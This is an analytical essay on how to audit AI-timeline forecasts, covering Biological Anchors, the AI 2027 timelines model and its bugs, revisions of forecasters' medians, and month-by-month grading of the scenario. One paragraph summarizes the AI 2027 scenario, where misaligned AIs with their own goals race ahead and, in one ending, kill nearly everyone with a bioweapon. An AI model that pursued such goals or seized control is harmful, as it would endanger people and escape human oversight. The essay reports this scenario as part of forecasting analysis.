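Suppose a reader trusts both sides equally and the answer to each of the last three questions in the table is no. If the questions are independent, the reader's trust in the early side should fall from 50% to 7%. If all three reflect one underlying fact, such as slow adoption by companies, only the project question should count, and trust should fall to 20%. The right figure is somewhere between the two. If all three answers are yes, trust in the early side should rise to between 89% and 99%. If AI completes the projects but the companies keep their engineers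 and revenue falls short, trust should be about 56%, close to where it started.

Both forecasters should also write down in advance how far they will move their dates, because people defending a date can usually explain away results that go against it. The early forecaster might agree to a median no earlier than 2035 after three "no" answers, and the late forecaster to one no later than 2038 after three "yes" answers.

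A late forecaster might reasonably refuse these terms. If their date is for HLMI and depends on when a robot will be able to wire a house, then office projects, engineers and revenue don't test it. They should propose their own event, such as a robot wiring a new house without help by the end of 2028. They might give it a 2% chance, and the early forecaster would have to say whether AI that can do a leading lab's research could also solve robotics that quickly.

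## Auditing a forecast that comes from a model

A calculated date is easier to challenge than one based on intuition, because whoever calculated it had to write down what it depends on. A reader can list the inputs, mark which were measured and which were guessed, and change them one at a time to see how far the date moves. The reader can also run the model backward to see whether it reproduces the past, and compare its predictions for the next year or two with what happens. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to do this for every influential model of AI progress, as people already do for climate and economic models.

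### Biological Anchors and the input nobody worried about

The best-known model of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020). As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes it, Cotra first estimated how much computation a human brain does, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that does as much. With the methods of 2020, training would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so Cotra projected how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and companies would spend more, to find the year when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew which comparison with biology was right, so Cotra made several and took a weighted average. The most extreme counted the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations, while GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had needed about 10²³. The median date was in the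 early 2050s, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to 2040.

The biological estimates attracted much of the criticism. They span many powers of ten, which accounts for much of the forecast's width, but they don't seem to be why its central date now looks too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-authored *AI 2027* and has reasons to like this kind of model.) The error was in the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson had it growing about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's later data put it at 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of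 the assumed 30%.

Some arithmetic shows why this mattered so much. Suppose AI in 2020 was twelve powers of ten short of the requirement:

- at 3.6-fold a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years
- at 10.7-fold a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

A tenfold error in the biological estimate would shift the date by less than two years at the slower rate. The estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 to shift the date as much as the error in growth does. These calculations hold growth constant, so they don't reproduce the model's dates, but a 2025 recalculation of Davidson's version using Epoch AI's figures moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

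Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Cotra based the estimate mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed for a given result had halved every 16 months, then lengthened the halving time because progress toward a harder goal might be slower. Anyone who asked how much research supported each input could have found the weak one in 2020. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed it out, but only in passing. Cotra also entered algorithmic progress as a single value instead of a range, which helps explain why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as most forecasters' central estimates today.

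We can't know what would have happened if the growth rate had been right. A reader of Astral Codex Ten worried that forecasters adjust predictions that sound too absurd to believe. If the model had produced a date of 2030 back in 2020, its author might have looked for something else to change.

### Where the year in *AI 2027* came from

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario on April 3, 2025. In it, clumsy AI agents appear in mid-2025, and by early 2026 AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast as it would with people alone. In March 2027 the leading American company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. By then China has stolen an earlier model. The AIs then improve their successors, and by the end of the year AI far outdoes people at every cognitive task. In one ending the companies keep racing,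 and in 2030 AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a committee slows development for a few months, and the American AIs turn out to have the goals people wanted.

*AI 2027* takes its title from its authors' most likely year, not their median. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated."

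Lifland explained the mismatch in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. That median later slipped, but moving the whole story by a year would have been a lot of work. The timelines model came late in the project, and Lifland says its main purpose was to explain the team's reasoning, not to generate the scenario's dates. A mistake in the model therefore doesn't refute the year in the title, though it removes one reason to believe it. Kokotajlo did, however, move his median from 2027 to 2028 largely because of the model.

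### Changing one input at a time

The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's trend in time horizons, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% weight to a variant in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon grows until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that length at ten years of human work, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. The model then adds some time for the coder to become cheap and fast, and subtracts time because AI speeds up the research.

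The table leaves out those last two adjustments. With the accelerating variant and Lifland's threshold, the horizon must double 16.3 times, which takes 37 months. Each row changes one input.

| Input | Where it came from | Published value | Changed to | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | | 37 |
| Starting horizon | METR's measurement | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 38 |
| Starting horizon | METR's measurement | 15 minutes | 15 nanoseconds | 45 |
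| First doubling time | METR's data, plus a choice of period | 4.5 months | 7 months | 57 |
| Shortening per doubling | Judgment | 10% | 5% | 51 |
| Shortening per doubling | Judgment | 10% | None | 73 |
| Threshold | Judgment | 10 years | 1.5 months | 29 |

The input with the least data behind it can add three years to the forecast, while the best-measured input hardly affects it. This was the core of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the blogger titotal, a computational physicist. The critique pointed out that the first version of the model treated the 10% as certain, although few numbers affected the result more.

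The shortening also explains the row about nanoseconds. An endless series of shrinking doublings takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.10, or 45 months, so the horizon reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever its starting length. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part. A Reddit user ran the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

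AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is reasonable. Starting from 7.5 minutes would then delay the forecast date by five months instead of less than one, and starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay it by about 160 years. The published model was flawed in letting people change the starting horizon without changing the first doubling. The flaw probably had little effect on the date, because nobody thinks METR's measurement was wrong by a factor of billions.

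The acceleration is harder to defend. The authors argue that AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. They also think long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should come more easily. titotal replied that near the end of the curve, the horizon would grow from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks, and asked what in ordinary development could cause that.

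After the exchange, the group thought it should have given acceleration more than 45%, but conceded that past data offer little evidence either way. Lifland then estimated the shortening from his own experience of coding, without checking how it would affect the date. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 7% per doubling, which comes to 45 months in the table's sum. Comparing weeks with years gave about 30%, which comes to 15 months. Lifland settled on 8% for the next model, which is a sensible compromise, but this input still comes from one person's intuition about what makes long projects hard.

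### Running the model backward

titotal found the worst error by running the model into the past. For 2022 it implied that AI research was moving at about 0.6 times the speed it would have without AI. Nobody believed that AI had been slowing research down, and Jurkovic's own estimate was that it had helped by 3 to 30%.

The cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI was speeding up research 1.1 times at the start and would be speeding it up 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived, and it had to fill in the values between. Lifland had meant to interpolate AI's contribution, the part above 1, but the code interpolated the total. For the halfway point this gives:

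- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The simulated AI was therefore helping far too much and far too early. Fixing this alone made the median date for the superhuman coder nine months later. After the group also fixed problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few it noticed itself, Lifland's median in this version had moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It had first replied that titotal's points would not significantly move its overall median, but it later withdrew that remark.

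So the date moved by 27 months without any news about AI. That shift is larger than most of the changes these forecasters have made in response to evidence, which suggests adding a couple of years to the error bars of any new model that outsiders haven't yet examined in detail.

With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fits METR's older measurements quite well. The authors say this is partly luck, because they had never checked the fit. But a good fit doesn't settle much. titotal fitted two different curves to the same 11 points, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity and the other reached a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave dates from less than a year away to never. titotal didn't endorse any of them and declined to propose another.

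Running a model backward is therefore a good way to expose mistakes but a poor way to choose between possible futures. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks much of the dispute concerned how closely a model has to match the past, and that titotal sometimes asked for too close a match. The AI 2027 forecasters reply that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. But one reader of the critique objected that if forecasters pick the curve and then the numbers that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland said that he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent.

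### Later, then earlier

The group has kept a record of its medians, which few forecasters do. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
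| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

The medians moved later during 2025, and in December the group replaced its model. The new model put full coding automation about three years later than the old one had, as readers noted in comments that AI Futures Project answered. In April 2026 the forecasts for the Automated Coder moved earlier, and Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028. In the August update, the group described its dates as "slightly shorter". By November the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

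Those dates don't all refer to the same milestone. The superhuman coder used in 2025 was a slightly higher bar than the Automated Coder that replaced it, and a superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone. The thresholds have also changed. In the first model, Lifland required a horizon of ten years for the superhuman coder. A reader of the December model found that he now required 125 years for the easier Automated Coder, while Kokotajlo required three. At a steady doubling time of five and a half months, the horizon would take about two and a half years to grow from 3 to 125 years, which is roughly the difference between the two men's dates.

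Newspapers had trouble reporting these forecasts accurately. A typical story from January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, contrasted the scenario's 2027 with a new forecast of the early 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues listed errors in several such articles. Some implied that the group had been confident of 2027. Others compared the old most likely year with a new central date, which exaggerates any delay, or attributed the numbers on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

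The mistake was still being repeated in October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had never moved between those dates, and by October he had been revising toward earlier dates for half a year. The group is partly to blame, because it put a year in the title and, as it admits, didn't display its medians prominently. Anyone who reads that a forecaster has "delayed" a date should look for the old and new forecasts of the same event, by the same person, in the same form.

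### Learning or escaping

Forecasters should change a forecast when they learn something, but they may also change it to avoid being wrong, and the record of their changes helps to show which they are doing. Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both earlier and later, and he changed each median in the table before its date had passed, so he hasn't yet replaced a date that had already failed. However, his median for AGI was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026, so the predicted date was no closer after three years. That can be an honest response to slow progress, but if it continued for another decade, it would look like a way to avoid being wrong.

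A model makes it possible to ask which input changed. For the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of new METR results, as well as cutting his threshold from three years to one. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes and ignoring acceleration:

- old doubling time, old threshold: 12.3 doublings × 5.5 months = 68 months
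- new doubling time, old threshold: 12.3 × 4 = 49 months
- new doubling time, new threshold: 10.75 × 4 = 43 months

About three quarters of the change comes from the doubling time, which others can check against METR's data. The rest comes from Kokotajlo's impression of one new AI model. The date from the full forecasting model moved less because that model includes acceleration. Forecasters could make such changes easier to audit by running last year's forecasting model on this year's measurements before changing anything else, and publishing that date next to the new one.

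A revision is more worrying when it changes the question being forecast. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group admits that it had been unclear about this before. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the authors were leaving them out, and it has now edited the documents. The clarification is welcome, but nobody can say for certain what the earlier dates meant.

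In the same update, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three ways of setting the model's end point gave nearly the same date. One uses METR's time horizons, another uses coding uplift, and the third uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since one person chose the inputs for all three and the same model converted them into dates. The revenue method, for example, requires a guess at how much a company would be earning when it no longer needed human programmers. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they concede that they may have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs for it.

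A reader of the December model asked whether anyone could test it before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended. Redwood Research similarly complained that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 came without any intermediate predictions. Redwood gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true and had to work out for itself what would need to happen in the months before.

### Grading the scenario month by month

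*AI 2027* is easier to test than either, because it describes what should happen at each stage. It made claims about the middle of 2025, so readers could start checking it then, whereas a forecast that gives only the year 2027 can't be proven wrong until 2028. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, covering the following five years. It predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports in 2024. Both happened in late 2022, so readers could see by then that he had expected some things too late.

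*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so on this measure reality moved at about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, was far too high. The best score was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%.

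Their overall figure was about 65%, but the choice of measures and weights affects it a great deal.

| What is compared | Pace of reality relative to the scenario |
|---|---|
| February 2026, averages and medians over categories | 58–66% |
| February 2026, mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
| February 2026, median of the individual predictions | 84% |
| Time horizon, against a typical path from the 2025 model | 104% |
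| Time horizon, against the graph first published | 66% |
| August 2026, several measures and methods | 70–90% |

Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted categories equally because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of how capable AI is becoming. That is a good reason, and the equal weighting also gave them the less flattering result.

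The two rows on time horizons are harder to grade. The graph that the authors had shared widely did not come from their model, as titotal discovered, and it contained an error that made the predicted horizons for 2025 too long. The predictions implied by the model were almost exactly right, but progress was a third slower than predicted by the graph that readers had seen in 2025. A fair grader should probably report both results, as the authors did.

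Another low mark, the 17% given to the scenario's figure for how much AI was speeding up research, may be too harsh. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of where AI stood in early 2025. A METR study published after the scenario had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. AI's help may therefore have grown at a respectable rate, but from a lower base. The author also explained that the 80% score for money averages revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, with valuation, which was behind it.

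By August the group put the pace at 70 to 90%. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the set of predictions had also changed. The group dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing forecasts for late 2025, many of which were nearly right. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether these changes raised or lowered the overall figure.

The August review also covered events. The authors thought their section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate, and that a Chinese lag of about six months was roughly right. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario by the middle of 2026, and they thought the leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario. Their biggest numerical error was on public salience, because the survey they had chosen showed no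 rise in concern about AI. They left this miss in the review but wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after it contradicts the forecast is no longer using it as a test.

The forecasters behind *AI-2027* graded it themselves, and some of their grades were generous. *AI-2027* predicted that programmers would give AI agents instructions through Slack or Teams. This didn't happen much, but they counted the prediction as correct in spirit. *AI-2027* also described a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the forecasters found a gap of zero to two months. One reader asked which company was supposed to be ahead, since the answer would affect several other grades. Outsiders haven't been noticeably stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027*,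 written in the autumn of 2025, found reality only about a month behind the forecast.

A pace can be converted back into dates. In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the jump would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70 to 90%, it would begin between March and October 2027. These dates assume a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to change, and they moved the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

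Some of the scenario's markers for 2026 can now be checked. The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so the larger of them must have been at $50 billion or more five months before the end of the year. The scenario also had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. In November the group estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close. Time horizons are further behind. By the end of 2026, a typical path from the 2025 model reaches about three weeks of work at 80% success, and the path the group later fitted to the same scenario using its newer model reaches about a year of work. GPT-6 Astra manages about a week at 50% success, and its horizon at 80% must be shorter.

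All of these markers come before the part of the story that made it famous. They measure how quickly AI was approaching automated coding, but provide much less evidence about whether automated coding would lead to superintelligence within a year, or what goals such AI would have. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident about whether the jump to superintelligence would begin in 2027.
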